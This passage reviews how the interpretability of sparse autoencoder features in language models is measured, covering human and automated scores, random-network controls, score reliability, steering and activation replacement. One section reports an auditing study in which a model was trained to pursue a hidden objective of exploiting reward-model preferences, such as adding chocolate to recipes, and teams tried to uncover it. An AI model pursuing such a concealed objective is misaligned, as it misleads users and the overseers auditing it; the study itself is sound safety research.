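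Liu and colleagues asked two researchers experienced with SAEs to judge explanations of 40 features. Each explanation linked what activates a feature to how the feature affects the model's output. For example, an explanation might link a feature's response to cats with an increase in the model's use of affectionate words. The raters did not see the automated score or each other's ratings. The rank correlation between the automated score and the raters' plausibility ratings was 0.81 for one rater and 0.78 for the other, compared with 0.87 between the two raters. The automated score matched one rater's judgment of whether an explanation was good enough to pass in 38 of the 40 cases, and the other's in 37.

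These figures come close to the agreement between experts, but they are less relevant here because the raters judged whether an explanation was plausible and did not predict activations. Liu and colleagues also chose the features to include low, middle and high scores, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. When they compared two language models on a larger and less balanced set of explanations, the rank correlation was only 0.65, and the models agreed on 80.4% of pass decisions. The judge's agreement with people might also be lower on a typical set of features.

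Some studies now use only language models as raters. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) followed the design of the earlier human studies, but had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate 75 features for coherence on a five-point scale, without telling them which SAE each feature came from. The two models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. This agreement shows that the ratings are not arbitrary, but both models could be wrong in the same way about what people find coherent. In the intruder test, for instance, QwQ's and Llama 3.1 70b's scores correlated at 0.89 with each other, but only at 0.78 and 0.77 with the human scores. Noise in the human scores explains some of that gap, but probably not all.

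### Judges that outperform people

Language models have done better than people at writing explanations in some studies. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method that used GPT-3 to explain features of the language model BERT. Its explanations scored higher than human-written ones, although the scores came from the method's own automated test. They also describe MAIA, a system that runs its own experiments on image networks. For artificial neurons with a known function, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to human-written ones.

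Predicting activations is a different skill, and people did better than models in both studies that compared them directly. They outperformed GPT-4 at simulating activations in 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at judging the intruder test. The 2026 studies used more capable models but measured agreement with people instead of comparing accuracy, so they don't show whether models have overtaken people.

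A judge that detects subtler patterns than people do would give high scores to features that no person could predict. Its score would still measure whether a feature follows some pattern, but not whether people can understand it. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, the weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8b, found the intruder only 27% of the time and also agreed least with people, so a more capable model was a better proxy for human judgment. Once a judge outperforms people, greater capability could make it a worse proxy, and a correlation measured with an older model would not reveal the change.

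## Negative controls and repeat measurements of automated scores

An automated score that agrees with people on a sample of features may still be untrustworthy elsewhere. Researchers can look for problems without recruiting human participants. In a negative control, they apply the score where a valid measure should detect nothing. In a repeat measurement, they change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the score changes. Scores for language-model features have done poorly on both checks, but the negative-control results can be interpreted in more than one way.

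### Language models with random parameters

A language model with random parameters has learned nothing about language. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such models and scored the features in the usual way. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

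| Version | How it differs from the normal model |
|---|---|
| Trained | No difference |
| Untrained | Has the random parameters from which training started |
| Randomized | Has random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomized except embeddings | As above, but keeps the learned tables that convert tokens to numbers and back |
| Noise input | Has trained parameters, but receives new random numbers each time a token occurs |

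Llama 3.1 70b explained 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then performed the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Only the noise-input version scored close to chance. The detection test gave similar results.

The gap in automated scores between trained and randomized Pythia models was widest for the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrows with size, which is a little worrying because the models people most want to understand are far larger than any in the Pythia family.

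### A faulty score or a weak standard

One interpretation of high scores on random networks is that the score is faulty, because there is nothing in these networks to understand. The other is that random networks do contain predictable features, and that predictability is an easy standard to meet.

The features mostly support the second interpretation. One feature from an untrained model is active on the word "papers", whether the text is about abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. Others respond to "trainers", "tasks" or "small". A random network can have such features because the word "papers" always enters it as the same list of numbers. The layers scramble that list in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a direction that stands for the word. The noise-input version breaks the link between the word and its numbers, and its scores collapse, so the score does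 depend on whether there is a pattern.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log₂ *pₜ*,

where *pₜ* is token *t*'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still got high scores. In the randomized versions, features with a wide spread tended to score badly. So trained models do contain something extra, but an average score conceals it.

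Nobody seems to have tested people on features from a randomized language model, but people would probably do well on many of them. One such feature is most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A person would notice the shared word and easily find the intruder among five passages. A language model gave a much worse explanation, describing the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. For features like this one, the automated score may underestimate how predictable a random network is.

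The result therefore also counts against human tests if researchers treat success as evidence that a network has learned a concept. The untrained image network whose units respond to colour is a similar case. The problem may be smaller where a useful concept, such as a knight fork in chess, is not a single item in the input the way the word "papers" is. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

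### SAEs with random parts

Another kind of negative control impairs the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the original activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of these at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

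Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features from each SAE. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation from up to 15 strongly activating passages, then used it to classify 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones. With a common type of SAE, the fully trained version had an average score of 0.90. A "soft-frozen" version, whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points, averaged 0.88, though the paper's abstract gives 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

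However, the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, because its encoder was trained without restriction, and the encoder determines which passages activate a feature. Its directions could also move a fair distance, since each only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers correctly calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true feature, but an SAE feature may not need to get that close to be useful.

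The version with a random, fixed encoder is a better control for predicting activations, because each feature's response is a random mixture of the model's activations and only the threshold is learned. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The test can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, at least on average. But guessing would produce far fewer scores above 0.7, since a judge who guesses on 100 passages almost never gets more than 70 right. Some random mixtures evidently respond to something a language model can describe.

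Korznikov and colleagues also compared random and trained SAEs on images, using CLIP. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, so the trained SAEs did not always stand out from the random ones. The team compared the features by eye, without a forced-choice test.

Their experiment on artificial data separately tests whether an SAE finds the right features. They generated lists of 100 numbers, each by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which were used much more often than others. Three of the four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The experiment is evidence against trusting accurate reconstruction as a sign that an SAE has found the right features. It bears on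 predictability only indirectly, because the researchers did not score these features for interpretability.

### Repeating the measurement

If a feature scores 0.8 on one run and 0.5 on the next because the second run randomly drew different example passages, the score mostly reflects the passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how often this happens, using about 250 features per condition from SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varied the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanation, the wording of the explanation and the type of SAE. Gemini Flash was always the judge.

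The analysis is a variance decomposition, which treats each score as an overall average plus separate contributions from sources such as the feature, the text collection and the draw. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent contributions add up, so each source accounts for a share of the total.

For detection on Pythia-160M, the text collection accounted for 60% of the variance, the draw for 20%, the explaining model for 11%, the wording for 8% and the type of SAE for 1%. For simulation, the draw was the largest source, at 50%. The type of SAE reached 15% in one case, detection on Apertus-8B, and was otherwise at most 3%. (The main text gives somewhat different percentages from the full table in the appendix, which these figures follow.)

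These shares add up to about 100% with nothing left for differences between features, so they can't show how much of a score belongs to the feature itself. A second statistic does. The intraclass correlation is

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

This statistic is 1 if each feature always gets the same score, and around 0 if a feature's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. Estimates can be slightly negative when the true value is near 0. The table gives the result for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

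| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The low values for text collections may be partly legitimate, because a feature for programming syntax has little to respond to in Wikipedia. The draw's effect on scores has no similar justification. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

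Some of the instability in simulation may be specific to this experiment. On Pythia-160M, the average score over all features was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. With 239 features, the random choice of each feature's examples should move the average by only about 0.02. Something that affected all the features at once must have changed between draws, perhaps a shared set of test passages or an error in processing.

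The detection results don't have this problem, since their average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Their low values have a more ordinary cause. The test used only about ten active and ten inactive passages per feature, and the features' scores were close together to begin with, so a little noise was enough to reorder them. Averaging several draws would help. If the errors are independent, the average of *k* draws has a reliability of

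*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the value for one draw. Reaching 0.75, which the researchers consider good, would take about 14 draws for Pythia-160M and 40 for Apertus-8B. That is affordable with a cheap judge, but few people would guess that they needed so many.

### Ranking two methods

These results matter most when someone compares two types of SAE using scores from different papers, because the observed gap then combines the true gap with the difference between the two test procedures. On Pythia-160M, the same SAE had an average simulation score of 0.71 on general text and 0.57 on computer code. A reader who didn't know the text had changed could easily think the higher score came from a better SAE.

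The danger is smaller within a single study. If both SAEs are scored with the same text, explainer and judge, anything that raises or lowers all scores equally cancels out, leaving noise and any setting that happens to favour one SAE. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* makes the stronger claim that a comparison with one text collection and one draw can't be trusted, but its variance shares alone don't establish that. The small share for the type of SAE also doesn't prove that the scores are insensitive, because the three types compared may be about equally interpretable.

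The disagreement between tests is a better reason for caution. On Pythia-160M, the largest gap between two types in simulation scores was 0.44 standard deviations, but the same pair differed by only 0.01 in fuzzing scores. A ranking that appears on one test but not another is weak evidence about interpretability in general.

Choosing individual features is even riskier. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as random lists would. Researchers who pick the "most interpretable" features from a single run may be picking features that scored high by chance.

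### Errors that repetition doesn't reveal

Repeating a measurement does not reveal an error that the score consistently fails to detect. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined 300 of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. It tested each explanation using sentences that a language model wrote to fit it and text that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the text that fitted the explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. According to its explanation, one neuron responded to days of the week, but it was active on "Wednesday" and on part of a sentence about Philadelphia, and inactive on "Thursday".

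Within this group, the simulation score had a correlation of about −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. All the scores were already high, which leaves little room for a correlation, but a high score still did not ensure high accuracy on the new test.

Those explanations were of neurons and were written by an early model. SAE features might do better, and a test without explanations would show whether the feature itself is at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran such a test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it for new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages that activate it.

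A made-up example shows how a feature can pass a detection test and fail this one. In a set of a million passages, 1,000 are requests for help with a crime. A feature is active on an arbitrary 300 of those requests and on nothing else, and its explanation is "requests for help with a crime". In a detection test with 100 active and 100 random inactive passages, all the active ones fit the explanation. The inactive ones come from 999,700 passages, only 700 of which are such requests, so the sample will probably contain none, and the judge will then get everything right. But if a model writes ten new requests for help with a crime, only about three will activate the feature. An alarm based on the feature would therefore miss most such requests.

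Neither recall nor detection reveals the problem. An intruder test would also miss it, as would a person doing the standard forced-choice task, because neither task includes inputs that should activate the feature but don't.

In an SAE with about a million features, Tian and colleagues found that 82 (6%) of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers excluded almost 80% of the features they sampled. The excluded features were either rarely active or failed to respond even to shortened versions of their own examples.

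To check whether the new passages were at fault, people compared them with a feature's real examples without knowing where they came from. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The check covered only 102 passages, and one of the researchers was among the raters, but it makes bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini an unlikely explanation for most failures.

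One known cause is feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an SAE feature that seems to respond to words starting with "s" but is inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word is active instead. *SAEBench* (2025) gives an example of a feature that activates on 95% of such words and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who has seen only words that activate the feature would have no reason to suspect the exceptions.

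### Training for a higher score

The warning about training image networks to raise their machine interpretability score also applies to SAEs. For instance, an SAE could devote more features to single words. These features would be easy to predict, so the score would rise even if the SAE revealed less about what the model had learned.

The danger is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have trained a network or an SAE directly on one of these scores and then tested whether people understood it better. A few results come close to such a test.

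Heap and colleagues trained a very small SAE on a one-billion-parameter model. It had only twice as many features as the activation vector had entries, with four features active at a time. It reconstructed the model's activations much less accurately than their standard SAE, but its features got about the same interpretability scores. A developer who looked only at those scores would not notice how much the SAE had left out.

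Tian and colleagues cite *SAEBench* as finding that wider SAEs get higher interpretability scores. But in their own tests, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in seven types of smaller SAE. Choosing the width by the interpretability score alone would therefore favour less sensitive features. Nobody tested people on both widths, so it is unknown whether they would understand the wider SAE any less.

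The clearest measured example involves sparsity, an older proxy. SAE training penalises feature activity because researchers expect sparse features to be easier to understand. On the word "short", a feature for words starting with "s" and a feature for "short" would normally both be active. If the direction for "short" also encodes the first letter, the "s" feature can stay inactive, which lowers the penalty. This makes the SAE sparser but the "s" feature harder to understand correctly.

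A direct test would be easiest in image networks. Researchers could train one network to have a higher machine interpretability score, leave a matching network unchanged, and give people the forced-choice test on both. At 2023 prices, testing 84 units from each network would cost about $800 in total.

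## Whether predictable features matter to the model or its users

A feature can be easy to predict but of little use. Researchers have found no sign that more accurate image networks have more predictable units. For language models, they have studied how well features can control what a model writes, whether predicted activations can replace real ones, and whether features help people find a model's faults.

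### Steering with interpretable features

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it writes. To steer with an SAE feature, researchers replace the activations **x** with

**x** + *αm***d**,

where **d** is the feature's direction, *m* sets the scale (for example, the feature's highest activation) and *α* is the strength they choose. Amplifying a feature for cakes should make the model write about cake.

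In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more predictable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench score, the share of a language-model judge's predictions that are correct. To measure steering, a judge rated the model's text 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the intended concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. It is zero if any rating is zero, as when the text only repeats "cake".

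Wang and colleagues then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's tau summarises the result. Without ties, it is

τ = (*pairs that agree* − *pairs that disagree*) / *all pairs*.

The rank correlation between SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable of two SAEs therefore steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

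The true association may be somewhat stronger, because each SAE's steering score is based on only 100 features and five instructions per feature, and random error weakens a correlation. The association may also depend on sparsity. Among SAEs with about 50 features active per token, tau was 0.54, but among those with about 520 or 820 it was slightly negative. Each group contains only 15 SAEs, and only the tau of 0.54 was clearly different from zero. The study compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the more predictable features within one SAE steer better.

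Many features may have too little effect on the output to steer it. Wang and colleagues therefore amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens, and kept the features with the largest changes. They compared this method with the output score, an earlier selection method from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025).

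| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection roughly doubled the steering score or better, though all the scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. (Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 13% to 41%.)

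After selection, tau was −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. This tau relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not to its steering score afterwards. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit most from selection, but it leaves open whether interpretable SAEs still steer better once researchers have chosen good features. The paper nonetheless presents it as the link between interpretability and usefulness disappearing. Suppose selection raises an interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.20. Both scores double, so the gain is unrelated to interpretability, but the interpretable SAE still scores twice as high.

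### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A description of what activates a feature may not help predict the feature's effect on the output. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of the language model Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" was better for steering. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

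To measure this difference, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score is how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens. Few features scored high on both. In early layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero, and in late layers the pattern reversed.

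Features with strong effects may still be easy to predict, because the input score doesn't measure predictability. The score is high only if a feature promotes the same words that activate it. A feature that is active after "she brushed her long" and promotes "hair" would have an input score of zero, though a person could easily learn when it is active.

Filtering features by output score improved steering, but by less than the paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement suggests. The steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The larger figure comes from comparing the filtered features' scores with the lower scores an earlier study reported for unfiltered ones. Prompting the model scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features whose activations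 correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried to describe both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. One feature they studied is active mainly on text about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither fact explains the feature alone, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

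They compared the usual descriptions, which a language model writes from examples that activate the feature, with descriptions based on the feature's effects. To get the effect-based descriptions, they gave the language model either the tokens that the feature's direction promotes and suppresses or the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature. They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a description passed if five new sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than five unrelated ones. In the output test, they generated text while amplifying the feature and, separately, each of two random features. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

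For one group of SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on activating examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the two kinds based on the features' effects. The descriptions based on activating examples did better on the input test. Giving the language model both activating examples and information about effects raised the pass rate on the input test to about 67%, roughly ten points higher than with activating examples alone. So knowing a feature's effect also helped to predict when it would be active.

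Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the effect-based description was a more general version of the other, for another 23% the two made sense in combination, and for 13% they had no clear relation. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower for typical features.

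Some features are never active in the text that researchers search, so there are no examples to show a participant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the effects of these "dead" features and activated 62% of them in one part of the model and 9% in another. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes some features from the network's weights, without a text collection or an explaining model.

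Researchers could also have people take the output test instead of the language-model judge, to find out whether those who can predict when a feature is active also know what it does.

### Replacing activations with predictions

If predictions capture what a feature does inside a model, the model should still work when predicted activations replace the real ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this in one layer of Pythia-160M. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to produce part of a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on any one token. The procedure had four steps:

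1. Llama 3 8B read a one-sentence explanation of a feature and a passage, and rated how active the feature should be on the last token.
2. A calibration step converted the ratings into activations, so that each feature was active about as often and as strongly as in reality.
3. The 32 highest predicted activations replaced the real ones.
4. The rest of the model ran as usual, and the researchers measured how well it predicted the next token.

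With predicted activations, the model did about as badly as when Paulo and Belrose set the transcoder's output to zero. Its loss matched that of an early version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of the training text. The transcoder itself caused part of the increase in loss, since even with the real activations the loss matched that of a version trained on 25% of the text. An SAE gave similar results.

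This is a much stricter test than the ones researchers use to score features. A detection test typically has as many active passages as inactive ones, so a judge that recognises 90% of active cases and 99% of inactive ones would score about 95%. But inside the model, the judge has to assess all 32,768 features for every token. It would correctly mark 29 of the 32 active features and wrongly mark about 327 inactive ones, so only 8% of the features it marked would be active. Llama recognised only about 80% of inactive cases, which implies about 6,500 false alarms per token. Calibration removed many of these, but also many correct predictions.

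Replacing the features with the highest interpretability scores did less damage than replacing random ones, and features with higher detection scores had more accurate predictions. The scores therefore help rank explanations, but a high score doesn't show that an explanation is precise enough to replace the feature.

The comparison with zero is also weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems. Paulo and Belrose calibrated the ratings on 10,000 passages, too few for features that are so rarely active. When they used the true distribution of activations on the test passages instead, the predictions did better than zeroing. They expected calibrating on 100,000 passages to have a similar effect, but this was beyond their computing budget. A stronger judge with more detailed explanations might also do much better than an 8-billion-parameter model with one sentence per feature. Running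 the test in this form with people would be impractical, because its 327 million predictions would cost about $52 million at the 2023 image study's rate of 16 cents per answer.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later trained one language model to describe a whole activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the original activations. That figure measures how closely the activations match, so it isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's result, which measures the effect on the model's predictions.

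The researchers also edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation partway through a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and steered the model with the difference between the two. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the descriptions have some connection to what the model writes.

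But the descriptions can contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the variance figure compares activations and doesn't check whether the description is true. A replacement test doesn't check this either. Passing it would show that the descriptions carry enough information to run the model, but they could still mislead a person who read them.

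### Predicting and diagnosing whole models

Studies of practical benefit usually ask people about a whole model. In an early example, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues argued that we understand the rules a model uses if we can apply them to predict its output correctly. They recruited 1,150 people online to predict the decisions of image classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new images. Some also saw heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most, but only while studying.

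The heatmaps helped in two of the three scenarios. One classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background. By the last round, people who had seen the best kind of heatmap predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. Several kinds also helped people predict how a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families. None helped significantly with a classifier that often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps help little when both animals have similar ears and snouts, because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for there. The standard automated measure of heatmap quality, how much the classifier's score falls when the important pixels are removed, did not predict which heatmaps helped people.

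These results apply only partly to single units, because participants were learning a classifier's rule for choosing between two categories, whereas a single unit may contribute little to any decision. The warning about automated measures applies more broadly, and Biessmann and Refiano's smaller study of highlighted pixels supports it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a more realistic task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are programs that grade a model's answers during training. For instance, after training on invented documents that described reward models as favoring recipes with chocolate, the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who were not told about this investigated the model. The hidden objective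 was found by the three teams with access to the model itself and its training data, but not by the fourth, which could only exchange text with the model.

The fastest team used SAE features to help find the incriminating documents. Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler search for passages with similar meaning could have found them too, although other uses of SAEs did outperform that search. The game had only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, so it can't show how much the features contributed. The task was also unusually favourable, because some training documents stated the fault outright.

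Still, using a feature to find suspicious documents is close to what the standard prediction test measures, because the auditor mostly needs to recognise what the feature's strongest examples have in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested their written descriptions on the same flawed model, and the descriptions helped auditors find the cause even without the training data. Those auditors were AI agents, so the result is not direct evidence that the descriptions help people.

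Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, watched five doctoral students use SAE features to look for errors in a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Each student spent 30 minutes with a tool that ranks features by how often the model is wrong when each feature is active. The students liked the tool, but the study did not measure whether they diagnosed the errors correctly.

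The students' complaints, however, suggest that predictability matters to users, at least as a condition for trusting a feature. Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not respond as expected when the students typed in their own text. A feature could behave differently on a snippet copied from its examples, because its activation had depended on words outside the snippet. Prediction tests that use short passages may have the same problem.

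None of these experiments varied how predictable the features were. A direct test could give one group of auditors high-scoring features and another group low-scoring ones, and compare how often each group finds a planted fault.

### Comprehension and usefulness

A defender of prediction tests can reply that they are supposed to measure comprehension, not usefulness. Under the definition behind Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, a feature is interpretable if a person can tell its activating examples from the rest. The feature for "primary" may therefore be interpretable even though it is useless for steering. On this view, a tau of 0.298 is not a defect in the score.

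That reply is persuasive about steering, which depends on a feature's effects, but less so about the replacement experiment, which used predictions of the activations themselves. Those predictions failed mainly because the explanations could not rule out enough inactive cases, and a person who can't tell when a feature is inactive has not fully understood when it is active. The defender can still blame the one-sentence explanations and a weak judge, and argue that people who learn from examples might know more than they could write down.

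If a score measures only comprehension, as the reply claims, developers can't cite it as evidence that an SAE will help them control or audit a model. They would need separate evidence for each use.
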